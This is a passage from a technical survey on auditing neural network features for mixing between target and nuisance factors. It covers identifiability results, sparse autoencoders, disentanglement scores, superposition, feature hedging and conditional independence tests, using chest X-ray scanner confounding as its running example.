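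Hospital names are usually on file, so this is the easiest option after labels. But the proof requires the factors to be independent within each hospital, and age and effusion are correlated in all of them. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) adds that these earlier guarantees hold only in the limit of unlimited data, so they don't establish how many examples are enough.

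**Interventions.** If a hospital X-rayed every patient on one machine for a month, N would be constant. A feature that was constant that month but varied at other times would have to track N alone, because a feature mixed with T would still vary between patients. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang, 2022) proved that perfect interventions, which set a factor to a chosen value, identify the factors up to order and scale. Imperfect interventions leave each factor entangled with a few others. According to *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), Ahuja and colleagues could recover the factors without interventions only up to a linear mixture plus a constant, and only if the data are a polynomial function of the factors.

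Other results drop the restriction to polynomials. For two factors, *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) requires one perfect intervention on each factor, but not knowledge of which intervention targeted which factor. For any number of factors, *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) requires two interventions per factor. Even then, the recovered factors may not support causal conclusions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs an example in which a method identifies the factors up to order and scale, but the resulting causal model is not valid for the interventions that produced the data.

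### Sparse autoencoders trained on differences

Ordinary SAEs come with no guarantee that their units match single concepts. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, get such a guarantee by training on differences between activations. They run two texts through a finished language model, subtract one set of activations from the other, and train an autoencoder to rebuild the difference δ from as few units as possible:

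minimise E‖δ − q(r(δ))‖² subject to E‖r(δ)‖₀ ≤ β

Here r is the encoder, q is the decoder, and ‖·‖₀ counts the non-zero units. Training uses the sum of absolute values instead of this count because it is easier to optimise. Rebuilding the differences identifies the concepts up to a linear mixture. The limit on active units then rules out the mixture, because mixing the concepts would make the differences less sparse on average.

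The proof assumes that activations are a linear function of the concepts and that the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are varying concepts. The pairs that leave a given concept unchanged must, taken together, change every other concept. Two concepts may therefore be correlated, but they must not always change together. The limit β must also equal the true average number of changed concepts, which an auditor would not normally know.

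Changes in the concepts must also follow a continuous distribution, but changes in a two-valued scanner variable do not. If a pair of films differs by +1 in both T and N, then T + N changes by 2 and T − N does not change. The mixed features therefore need one active unit for this pair, while the clean ones need two. If T and N changed together more often than separately, the method would select the mixture.

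This approach suits an auditor better than most of the others because it works on a network that is already trained and can use any two inputs as a pair. It would be less convincing for chest X-rays than for text until someone shows that the activations of an X-ray network are close to linear in fluid, scanner and age.

### Scores for disentanglement

Researchers who know the true factors can score how well a set of features recovers them. The most common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each of the d factors with a different feature so that the average absolute correlation is as high as possible:

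MCC = (1/d) max over pairings π of Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, feature π(i))|

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, use a probe to predict each factor from all the features. They record the results in an importance matrix R, where Rᵢⱼ is the share of feature i in the prediction of factor j, so each column sums to 1. With L features and K factors, the first two scores are:

Disentanglement: Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

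Completeness: Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ

Dᵢ is 1 if feature i helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. Cⱼ is 1 if a single feature predicts factor j and 0 if all features contribute equally. The overall C is the average over factors. The overall D is an average over features, weighted by each feature's share of the total importance.

Here is an invented example with three features and two factors:

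| | Fluid | Scanner | Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Cⱼ | 1 | 0.04 | |

Row 1 sums to 1.2, so its shares are 0.83 and 0.17. Their entropy in base 2 is 0.65, which gives D₁ = 0.35. The features have weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so D = 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.61. Completeness is only (1 + 0.04)/2 = 0.52, mainly because the scanner information is spread over all three features. Feature 1 scores only 0.35 even though five-sixths of its importance is for fluid, so a low Dᵢ does not mean that a feature is mostly about the nuisance factor.

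Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's prediction error. Explicitness measures how simple a probe can be and still predict well. To calculate it, Eastwood and colleagues train probes of increasing capacity κ, plot their loss, and find the area A between this curve and its lowest point:

E = 1 − A / [½(κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)]

Here ℓ_base is the loss from a simple guess such as the average, and ℓ_best is the lowest possible loss. E is 1 if the simplest probe does as well as any other.

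Together, the scores can show what kind of mixing has occurred. A linear probe recovers T and N perfectly from the layer with T + N and T − N, so informativeness and explicitness are both 1, but disentanglement is 0. The features match the factors up to order and sign if there are as many features as factors, the simplest probe is linear, and all four scores are 1.

### How the scores fail when factors are correlated

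In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the scores on artificial features they had mixed in known ways, so any error came from the score itself. Of the 62 papers they found on recovering hidden factors, 25 used the MCC.

The MCC rises with the correlation between factors even if the features stay the same. Take the features T + εN and N + εT, where T and N have variance 1 and correlation ρ. The correlation between each feature and its own factor is

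(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

When features respond half as strongly to the wrong factor as to the right one (ε = 0.5), the MCC is 0.89 if the factors are independent and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9. On language data with two correlated concepts, sparse autoencoders trained on differences reached an MCC of 0.90, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 for ordinary SAEs. The gap is large, but because correlation between the concepts can raise the MCC, 0.90 is weaker evidence of clean features than it would be for independent concepts.

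The disentanglement score, by contrast, fell to near zero for moderately mixed features, which made them hard to distinguish from features that had recovered nothing. It can also drop below 1 for perfectly clean features if one factor determines another, because the probe can then use either feature to predict both factors.

For correlated factors, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues recommend R², the share of a factor's variance that a probe can explain from all the features together. The correlation doesn't affect R², but linearly mixed features get the same perfect score as unmixed ones. An auditor can therefore use it to check whether the layer holds the information, but not whether individual features are mixed.

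Small samples can also inflate the MCC. With half as many features as examples, pure noise reached an MCC of 0.83, because some of the many random features will correlate with each factor by chance. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues consider the MCC unreliable once there is more than one feature per ten examples. By that standard, evaluating the 1,024 neurons of DenseNet-121 requires at least 10,240 annotated films. They also advise always reporting the score of random features alongside that of the learned features.

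A score averaged over many factors can also hide the entanglement of a single pair. Träuble and colleagues found that standard scores missed the entanglement of their correlated pair, so they scored pairs separately. An auditor worried about fluid and scanner should likewise look at those two columns of the importance matrix.

The auditor can also resample the audit set so that fluid and scanner are independent. The MCC is then no longer inflated, and the features are unchanged. But this requires enough films of every combination of the two, which the test portion of the Spanish collection lacks.

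## How trained networks come to mix target and nuisance

Ordinary training rewards a network for correct answers, whether or not it keeps fluid and scanner in separate features. The two can end up mixed because they are correlated in the training data, because a layer has to represent more features than it has dimensions, or because the auditor's tool merges features that the network kept separate. How often this happens is harder to establish, and the relevant experiments seem at first to contradict each other.

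### Correlated training data

A network can learn to use a nuisance factor that correlates with the target because this makes it more accurate in the setting where it was trained, as in the pneumonia data from two hospitals. The factor helps especially on films with only faint signs of disease.

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) tracked this process during training on artificial data. Each input was a string of +1s and −1s. The core feature, a function of some positions, always gave the correct label. The spurious feature, a simpler function of other positions, agreed with the label with probability λ. In one version, the core feature was the product of the values at ten positions, and the spurious feature was the product of the values at four.

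The network learned the simpler feature first, which slowed down its learning of the core feature. A network that makes the best possible use of the spurious feature alone predicts with confidence λ. Its remaining error is 1 − λ on the examples where the spurious feature is right and λ on the others, so the average is 2λ(1 − λ), compared with 0.5 if there were no spurious correlation. The push that training gives to the core weights is proportional to this error, so it falls to a fraction

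4λ(1 − λ)

of its normal size. This is 0.36 for λ = 0.9 and 0.19 for λ = 0.95. The order of learning isn't universal, though. With functions that a network can learn piece by piece, the core and spurious features developed at the same time.

When λ was high, the network also kept the spurious feature long after it had learned the core one, even with a penalty on large weights. When λ was about 0.6, the spurious feature faded. To explain this, Qiu and colleagues write the output as a core part of strength γc plus a spurious part of strength γs, which gives the training loss

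−λ log φ(γc + γs) − (1 − λ) log φ(γc − γs)

where φ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. For λ = 0.9, the loss is lowest at γs = 2.2 if the network has learned nothing about the core feature. If the core feature alone already gives 95% confidence (γc = 3), the best γs is still 1.2. Qiu and colleagues expect γs to reach zero if γc grows without limit, but minimising their formula gives a floor of ½ log(λ/(1 − λ)), which is 1.1 for λ = 0.9 and 0.2 for λ = 0.6. Either way, any real network has a reason to keep using a strongly correlated nuisance factor.

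The output mixed the core and spurious features, but most individual neurons did not. In the artificial tasks, one group of neurons had large weights on the core positions and another had large weights on the spurious positions. Qiu and colleagues looked for the same split in image networks, using Waterbirds (birds on land or water backgrounds), Domino (a vehicle paired with a second, easier image) and CelebA (celebrities' faces). They retrained the last layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one. Each time, they counted the neurons whose weights exceeded a cut-off, and they called a neuron shared if it was counted both times. They then removed the shared neurons and measured performance again.

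| Dataset | Core neurons | Spurious neurons | Shared neurons | Core score before and after removal | Spurious score before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 0.834, 0.779 | 0.826, 0.816 |
| Domino | 86 | 81 | 5 | 0.804, 0.800 | 1, 1 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 0.814, 0.792 | 0.578, 0.542 |

Only 3% to 4% of the selected neurons were shared. The score is the fraction of correct predictions minus the fraction of wrong ones, so the largest loss, on Waterbirds, means accuracy fell from about 92% to 89%. Deleting those six neurons as suspicious would have done more harm than good, because they mattered more for recognising the bird than the background.

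This count probably understates mixing. Take two neurons with the values T + 0.3N and N + 0.3T, where T and N are each 0 or 1. The first neuron is at most 0.3 without an effusion (T = 0) and at least 1 with one, so it alone can predict T perfectly. The second can likewise predict N. Retraining could select a different neuron for each task, so the count would show no overlap even though both neurons are mixed. Qiu and colleagues also point out that their artificial data keep the core and spurious features completely separate, which real data may not. For example, a scanner's texture covers the same part of the film as the fluid.

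### Superposition

A layer with n neurons can hold at most n directions at right angles to each other. If the network stores more than n features in it, some of their directions must overlap. This overlap is called superposition, and it can mix a target with a nuisance factor even if the two are unrelated in the data.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how features become mixed in a small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 adds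 cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to the reading along each neighbouring direction. Researchers call this unwanted contribution interference.

Interference costs little if the features are rarely active together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case where one neuron stores two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise:

h = f₁ − f₂

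A decoder can read the neuron's positive values as f₁ and its negative values as f₂. It fails only when both features are present and cancel out. If each feature is present with probability p = 0.05, this happens on average once in 400 inputs, and the decoder recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 95%, of each feature's variance. A linear probe never recovers more than 50%, however rare the features are, so a low probe score does not mean that the information is missing. In a chest X-ray network, a rare disease and a rare scanner fault could share a neuron like this, and later layers could still separate them.

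However, a neuron can respond to two features without superposition. In the layer with features T + N and T − N, the directions of T and N are at right angles and only rotated relative to the neurons, so rotating the axes back separates them. No rotation can put the five directions of the pentagon at right angles. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, which a rotation doesn't change, and also require that some decoder can recover the features.

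Correlated features may overlap even more, because interference between them can be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found this when they trained a network to compress and reconstruct realistic data, namely lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of text. The network gave overlapping directions to words that occur together, so the presence of "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas". If interference were only noise, training should have pushed the directions as far apart as possible.

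Overlap also needs smaller weights. The researchers calculate that storing d features in nearly separate directions takes a total squared weight of about d. If the features are correlated enough to fit into m dimensions, a network can store them with a total of m. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, this reduces the total tenfold. Clusters of related words were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but they reappeared when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

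This suggests that a network trained on the Spanish X-ray collection, where most pneumothorax films came from Philips machines, might represent pneumothorax and Philips machines along overlapping directions. Every Philips film would then have a higher reading along the pneumothorax direction. Prieto and colleagues note that interference matches the signal less well when new data have different correlations, so the overlap that helped in training could cause errors at another hospital. They tested only text, though, and training a network to diagnose is different from training it to reconstruct its input.

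It is uncertain how much superposition explains in full-size networks. Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear which of their findings would carry over. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of features in a commercial language model, treats toy networks as proof only that superposition occurs in at least some situations (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2026). Researchers don't know a trained network's true features in advance, so they can't count them and compare the total with the number of dimensions.

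### Feature hedging by sparse autoencoders

An SAE can mix features that the network stores separately. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that this happens when an SAE has fewer units than there are true features and the features are correlated. A unit that should represent one feature then also represents part of another, because representing both badly gives a lower total error than representing one perfectly.

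Suppose a layer stores a scanner trace f₁ and fluid f₂ as two directions at right angles, each with length 1. All effusion patients go to this one scanner, so f₂ appears only together with f₁. Of all films, 30% have the scanner trace alone, 10% have both, and 60% have neither. The SAE has a single unit, whose direction lies at an angle θ from f₁ towards f₂. For a film with the scanner trace alone, the squared reconstruction error is sin²θ. For a film with both, it is 1 − sin 2θ. The expected error is therefore

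0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

A unit that represents the scanner alone (θ = 0) has an error of 0.100. The error is lowest, about 0.070, at θ ≈ 17°, where the unit contains 0.3 times as much fluid as scanner. Swapping the two percentages, so that the scanner trace usually comes with fluid, moves the best angle to about 40°, close to an equal mixture. An auditor would be right to call this unit mixed, but wrong to conclude that the network had mixed scanner and fluid.

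Chanin and colleagues trained single-unit SAEs on two features of this kind, with f₁ present in 25% of inputs, and varied the relation between them:

| Relation | Chance of f₂ when f₁ is present | Chance of f₂ when f₁ is absent | What the unit learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | f₁ alone |
| f₂ occurs only with f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | f₁ plus about a quarter as much f₂ |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | f₁ plus some f₂, or f₁ alone with a strong sparsity penalty |
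| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | f₁ minus some f₂ |

The sparsity penalty discourages active units, so it helps with a positive correlation, where a unit that contains some f₂ also becomes active when f₂ appears alone. In the other two correlated cases, mixing doesn't make the unit active more often, so a stronger penalty has no effect. Giving the SAE a second unit solved the problem for both positive and negative correlations.

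Nobody knows how many units would be enough for a real language model. To measure hedging, Chanin and colleagues added 64 units to trained SAEs and continued training, alongside copies without the new units. If an old unit had partly represented a missing feature, it should lose that part once a new unit represents the feature. They measured how far the old units moved along the new units' directions and subtracted the movement expected by chance. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, hedging was much worse at 4,096 units and below, but was still above zero at 65,536. In one case, a new unit responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old unit that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links and the kind of general feature that should be affected if the theory is right.

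Making the SAE wider can cause its own problem, feature absorption, in which a specific unit activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a unit for American cities may not activate for New York because New York has its own unit. In the X-ray case, a fluid unit might fail to activate on films from one scanner because a unit for fluid on that scanner activates instead. The fluid unit would then depend on the scanner, again because of the SAE. An auditor who finds a mixed SAE unit should therefore check whether it stays mixed in SAEs of other widths.

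### Are most features mixed?

These mechanisms make it plausible that most features are mixed, but the results of the best controlled test are less simple. Mueller and colleagues used an artificial grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labeled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). By repeating some sentences, they could control how strongly two concepts, such as science and positive sentiment, correlated. They then trained several kinds of SAE on activations from two language models that were already trained, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, so they introduced these correlations only into the SAEs' training data.

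Most SAE features were not mixed, judged by what they predict. A typical feature helped to predict only one concept, so disentanglement was high, and much higher than for the models' original neurons. Completeness was low for the SAEs because each concept was spread over many features. A probe generally needed about ten features before its performance levelled off, and with the simplest kind of SAE it had not levelled off even at 50.

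Mueller and colleagues then tested what the features do. For each value of each concept, they took the feature that correlated with it most strongly, set it to five times its highest normal activation, and let the language model continue its computation. This is called steering. Probes on the last layer measured how the log-odds of every concept changed. They defined selectivity as

selectivity = |change in the target concept| / sum of |changes in the other concepts|

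A score of 1 means that steering moved the target as much as everything else put together. Scores averaged over features were between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the SAE, the language model and the correlation:

| SAE type | Correlation | Pythia-70M: mean (best feature) | Gemma-2-2B: mean (best feature) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
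| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Trained on differences | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Trained on differences | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

ReLU SAEs are the simplest kind, and Top-K SAEs keep only a fixed number of the most active units. In every row, the average feature changed the other concepts more in total than it changed its own. The score is strict because it adds up the changes in seven to nine other values. With eight of them, a selectivity of 0.25 means that each changed on average about half as much as the target, and 0.84 means about 15% as much, so the side effects range from severe to moderate. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered mean selectivity in only two of the six comparisons, so correlation in the SAE's training data can't be the main explanation for these side effects.

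Interactions between features do not explain the side effects either. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00). This is compatible with the low selectivity, because additivity means only that one feature's effect does not depend on the other feature, while selectivity requires a feature to have no effect on other concepts. Suppose steering feature A adds 2 to the log-odds of positive sentiment and 1 to the log-odds of the science domain, while steering feature B adds 0.5 and 3. Steering both adds 2.5 and 4, so the effects are perfectly additive, even though A also changes the domain and B also changes the sentiment.

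A feature can predict one concept and still influence several because an SAE's encoder determines when a unit is active, while its decoder separately determines what that activity adds to the network. A unit could be active only for positive sentences and still add something that later layers process partly as science. Earlier work that Mueller and colleagues cite found that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. When they chose features by their estimated effect on the output instead, the changes were larger but slightly less selective.

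Some of the side effects may come from the size of the intervention, since five times the normal maximum can push a network into states it would never reach on its own. The experiment also covers only four simple concepts in artificial sentences, which are very different from chest X-rays. Still, it shows that a high disentanglement score is not enough to predict that a feature can be changed without affecting other concepts.

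The share of mixed features therefore depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues found few shared neurons because they counted large weights in two retrained classifiers. Mueller and colleagues found few mixed SAE features when they measured prediction, but widespread mixing when they measured the effects of steering. Benchmark scores can't resolve this disagreement. Shi and colleagues describe an audit of a common score for how well SAE units separate a target from a spurious property. On artificial data, a reference SAE that used the true features with their exact values ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs, partly because the same probes are used to choose the units and to score the result. A report that 5% or 80% of a network's features are mixed has a clear meaning only if it specifies the kind of feature, the test and the cut-off.

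## Testing whether a feature depends on a nuisance

An auditor who suspects that a feature is mixed needs to test whether b, the feature's response to the nuisance factor, differs from zero. A raw correlation between the feature and the scanner isn't enough, because part of it may come from the disease. The auditor has to compare films with the same disease status, which is simple when that status is binary and labeled correctly, but much harder otherwise.

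### Why plain correlation fails

Take the sum z = aT + bN + noise again, but code T as +1 for an effusion and −1 for none, and N as +1 for one scanner and −1 for the other. If all these values are equally common, T and N each have mean 0 and variance 1. Let r be the correlation between them. The noise is unrelated to both, so

cov(z, N) = b·var(N) + a·cov(T, N) = b + ar

The auditor sees only the total and can't tell how much of it is b.

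Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and r is 0.8, so the scanner matches the diagnosis on 90% of films. A pure target feature (a = 1, b = 0) has a covariance of 0.8 with the scanner and a variance of 1.25, so the correlation is 0.8/√1.25 = 0.72. A mixed feature (a = 0.6, b = 0.4) has a covariance of 0.88 and a variance of 1.154, so its correlation is 0.82. The two correlations are close, although only the mixed feature depends on the scanner.

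Among films with the same diagnosis, the features look very different. Changing the scanner now shifts z by 2b and nothing else. If the noise is normally distributed, the AUC for telling the scanners apart from z is

AUC at fixed T = Φ(2b / (0.5√2))

where Φ is the normal distribution function. This is 0.50 for the pure feature and 0.87 for the mixed one.

| Feature | Correlation with N, r = 0.8 | Correlation with N, r = 0.9 | AUC for N at fixed T |
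|---|---|---|---|
| Pure target (a = 1, b = 0) | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Mixed (a = 0.6, b = 0.4) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Opposed (a = 1, b = −0.8) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

A correlation cut-off of 0.78 would separate the first two features at r = 0.8. In an audit set with r = 0.9, the same cut-off would flag both, even for the same network. The AUC at fixed T does not depend on r.

An auditor who looked only at correlation would make the opposite error with the third feature and clear it, because its response to the scanner exactly cancels the correlation it inherits from the disease. At fixed T, however, the feature ranks the scanners almost perfectly in reverse, which is as informative as an AUC of 0.99.

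### Comparing films with the same diagnosis

The test checks for conditional independence, written z ⟂ N | T. This holds if the scanner (N) gives no further information about the feature (z) once the diagnosis (T) is known.

With a yes/no diagnosis, the auditor can split the films into two groups and test within each, which is called stratification. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, describe a simple way to get a p-value from such groups. The auditor computes a statistic, such as the average AUC for the scanner within the two groups. They then shuffle the scanner labels among the patients with an effusion, separately shuffle them among the patients without, and recompute the statistic. After M shuffles,

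p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (1 + M)

The shuffles keep the relation between scanner and disease but break any other link between scanner and feature. Adding 1 counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements, so a 5% test gives false alarms at most 5% of the time.

Stratification needs enough films of every combination of finding and scanner. At r = 0.8, an audit set of 1,000 films has 450 effusion films from one scanner and only 50 from the other. Even if the feature does not depend on the scanner, its AUC for separating the two scanners among effusion films will vary by chance, with a standard error of 0.04. With only four films from one scanner, like the pneumothorax films from Imaging Dynamics machines in the Spanish test set, the standard error is at least 0.14, so an AUC of 0.7 could easily be due to chance.

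Residualisation doesn't need groups, so it also works for a continuous target such as the volume of fluid. The auditor predicts z and N separately from T, subtracts the predictions from the actual values, and checks whether the residuals correlate. In the example above, the correlation is 0 for the pure feature, 0.43 for the mixed one and −0.69 for the opposed one.

Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, turn this into a test that allows any regression method. For each film, they multiply the two residuals to get Rᵢ, then compute

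√n × mean(R) / standard deviation(R)

and compare the result with a standard normal distribution. The test is valid for large samples if the mean squared errors of the two regressions, multiplied together, shrink faster than 1/n. It detects only dependence that survives averaging. If a scanner raised the feature in sick patients and lowered it equally in healthy ones, the products could average zero. Stratification would catch this if the auditor looked at each group separately.

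Some researchers regress a feature on the nuisance factor alone and keep the residual, which can create a dependence on the nuisance factor where there was none. For the pure feature, the slope of that regression is b + ar = 0.8, so the residual is T − 0.8N + noise. This is the opposed feature from the table, which depends on the scanner. In *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by regressing on the nuisance factor and the label together and subtracting only the part due to the nuisance factor, whose coefficient estimates b. In *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, Sinha and Raamana (2025) found in simulations with random forests that adjusting even for a true confounder could increase bias.

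Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, use both methods on models that predict which texts people prefer. Horror prompts might attract both more first-person stories and more upvotes, so first-person writing would predict upvotes without causing them. Comparing stories within a genre tests for this. They stratify by a spurious property if it appears in more than 60% of the data, delete it from the text if that is easy, and otherwise residualise the model's score. For upvotes on short stories, adjusting for 70 spurious properties lowered the AUC of their fullest model from 0.79 to about 0.74. They note that these controls also change what the model measures. After stratifying by length, for example, it predicts preferences among stories of similar length.

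### The partial and full confounder tests

*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) extends the shuffling idea to labels and confounders that can take any value. The tests use only the model's predictions Ŷ, the labels Y and the confounder N from the audit set, so they require no access to the model and no retraining.

- **Partial confounder test.** The null hypothesis is Ŷ ⟂ N | Y, meaning that any link between prediction and confounder is explained by the label. Rejecting it is evidence of confounding bias.
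- **Full confounder test.** The null hypothesis is Ŷ ⟂ Y | N, meaning that the confounder alone explains the model's success. Rejecting it is evidence that the model has learned something more.

The partial test begins by estimating how the confounder depends on the label. For a numerical confounder, Spisak fits a smooth curve and assumes normally distributed scatter around it. For a categorical one, a logistic regression gives the probability of each category.

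The next step is to shuffle the confounder in a way that preserves this relation. The algorithm repeatedly picks pairs of patients i and j and decides at random whether to swap their confounder values. The odds of a swap are

q(Nⱼ | Yᵢ) q(Nᵢ | Yⱼ) / [q(Nᵢ | Yᵢ) q(Nⱼ | Yⱼ)]

where q(N | Y) is the estimated likelihood of the value N for a patient with label Y.

Suppose the confounder is age, patients with an effusion average 11.2 years older than those without one, and ages in each group have a standard deviation of 15 years. If a 70-year-old has an effusion and a 40-year-old does not, the odds of swapping their ages are exp(−30 × 11.2/15²), or about 0.22. If instead the 40-year-old has the effusion, the odds are about 4.5. After many swaps, the ages assigned to effusion patients are still higher on average, but any other link between age and the prediction is gone.

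The test then computes R² between prediction and confounder for the real data and for each shuffled copy. The p-value is the fraction of copies whose R² is at least as high as that of the real data. The full test works the same way, except that it shuffles the labels while preserving their relation to the confounder, and computes R² between prediction and label.

Spisak tested the method on simulated data. The false alarm rate stayed near the intended 5% when the relations were curved or the distributions moderately skewed, and exceeded it only when the distributions were extremely non-normal. Partial Spearman correlation, a common rank-based alternative, gave too many false alarms even with slight departures from normality or linearity. With 1,000 examples, the partial test detected a confounder in 94% to 100% of runs when the confounder contributed about 4% of the variance in the predictions.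 With 100 examples, the confounder had to contribute about 12% for the test to detect it in 75% to 98% of runs.

Spisak then applied the partial test to models that predict a person's fluid intelligence or autism diagnosis from brain scans. The intelligence model used data from 999 people and the autism model used data from 866. Spisak trained the models on uncorrected data, on data with the confounder regressed out, and on data corrected with ComBat, which removes differences between batches.

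| Predicted property | Confounder | R² of label and confounder | R² of uncorrected prediction and confounder | p, uncorrected | p after regression | p after ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Acquisition batch | 0.032 | 0.071 | <0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Intelligence | Age group | 0.011 | 0.034 | <0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Autism | Imaging centre | 0.019 | 0.169 | <0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.009 |
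| Autism | Head motion | 0.028 | 0.111 | <0.0001 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Each uncorrected model's predictions were more closely related to the confounder than the true labels were, most of all for imaging centre. ComBat reduced the centre effect but left a detectable bias. Correcting for the centre raised the autism model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.75, so this confounder had been reducing accuracy. Correcting for motion lowered the AUC to about 0.70.

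A p-value of 1.0 means that every shuffled copy was at least as closely related to the predictions as the real confounder was. The real relation was therefore no stronger than the labels alone would produce, and possibly weaker, but the model can still depend on the confounder. For example, the opposed feature from the first table depends strongly on the scanner, yet its p-value would be 1 because its correlation is zero with the real scanner and about 0.37 with the shuffled copies. An auditor can avoid missing such dependence by replacing R² with a statistic that compares films at the same diagnosis, such as the correlation between residuals, and by checking for both unusually high and unusually low values.

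### Testing one internal feature

To test a feature, the auditor replaces the prediction with the feature's value z. The calculation remains valid because Spisak's method makes no assumption about how the predictions are distributed. This is useful for SAE units, which are zero on most inputs. The test may still have little power, because a unit active on 1% of 1,000 films has only ten non-zero values.

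In the simple sum, the partial test checks whether b is zero and the full test checks whether a is zero. If T is the right target and N really is a nuisance for the task, the two results together suggest a verdict:

| Partial test: does z depend on N at fixed T? | Full test: does z depend on T at fixed N? | Suggested verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Not detected | Yes | Legitimate |
| Yes | Not detected | Spurious |
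| Yes | Yes | Mixed |
| Not detected | Not detected | Undecided |

A result of "not detected" may only mean that the audit set is too small. With a very large audit set, the test can reject the null hypothesis even when b is too small to matter, so the auditor should report an estimate of b along with the p-value. There are also many more features than predictions to test. At the 5% level, testing the 1,024 neurons of DenseNet-121 would produce about 51 false alarms even if none of the neurons responded to the scanner.

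If a prediction depends on the scanner at fixed T, the scanner is associated with what the doctor sees. This doesn't follow if a feature depends on the scanner at fixed T, because later layers may cancel the effect, as in the network that adds T + N to T − N.

A layer can also depend on the nuisance even when each of its features passes the test separately. Let e be +1 or −1 at random, and suppose one feature equals e and another equals e × N. On both scanners, each feature is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so each passes. Their product is N, so a later layer that multiplied them could recover the scanner exactly. To rule this out, the auditor has to test the features jointly or test the output as well.

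### No test works without assumptions

Shuffling within groups is valid for any distribution as long as T has only a few values. Shah and Peters proved that no useful test has this guarantee when T is continuous. If a test gives false alarms at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which z and N are independent given T, then it also detects dependence at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which they are dependent. An auditor could do as well by flagging 5% of features at random. The result holds at any sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

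*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) illustrates the reason with an example, adapted here to the running case. Let T be the exact volume of fluid, and suppose z and N each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of T plus separate noise. They are independent given T, since T determines the digit they share. But no ordinary analysis would look at the thirtieth decimal, so z and N would seem to depend on each other even after accounting for T. For every real dependence, there is some hidden arrangement like this that a given test cannot distinguish from it, so a test that never raised false alarms for any such arrangement could never detect the real dependence.

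With a continuous T, no two films have the same value, so the auditor has to compare films with similar values and assume that z and N change smoothly with T. Spisak's test requires assumptions of this kind about how the confounder depends on the label, but none about the predictions. If the conditioning variable takes only two values, the theorem doesn't apply, because the auditor can run an ordinary independence test in each group.

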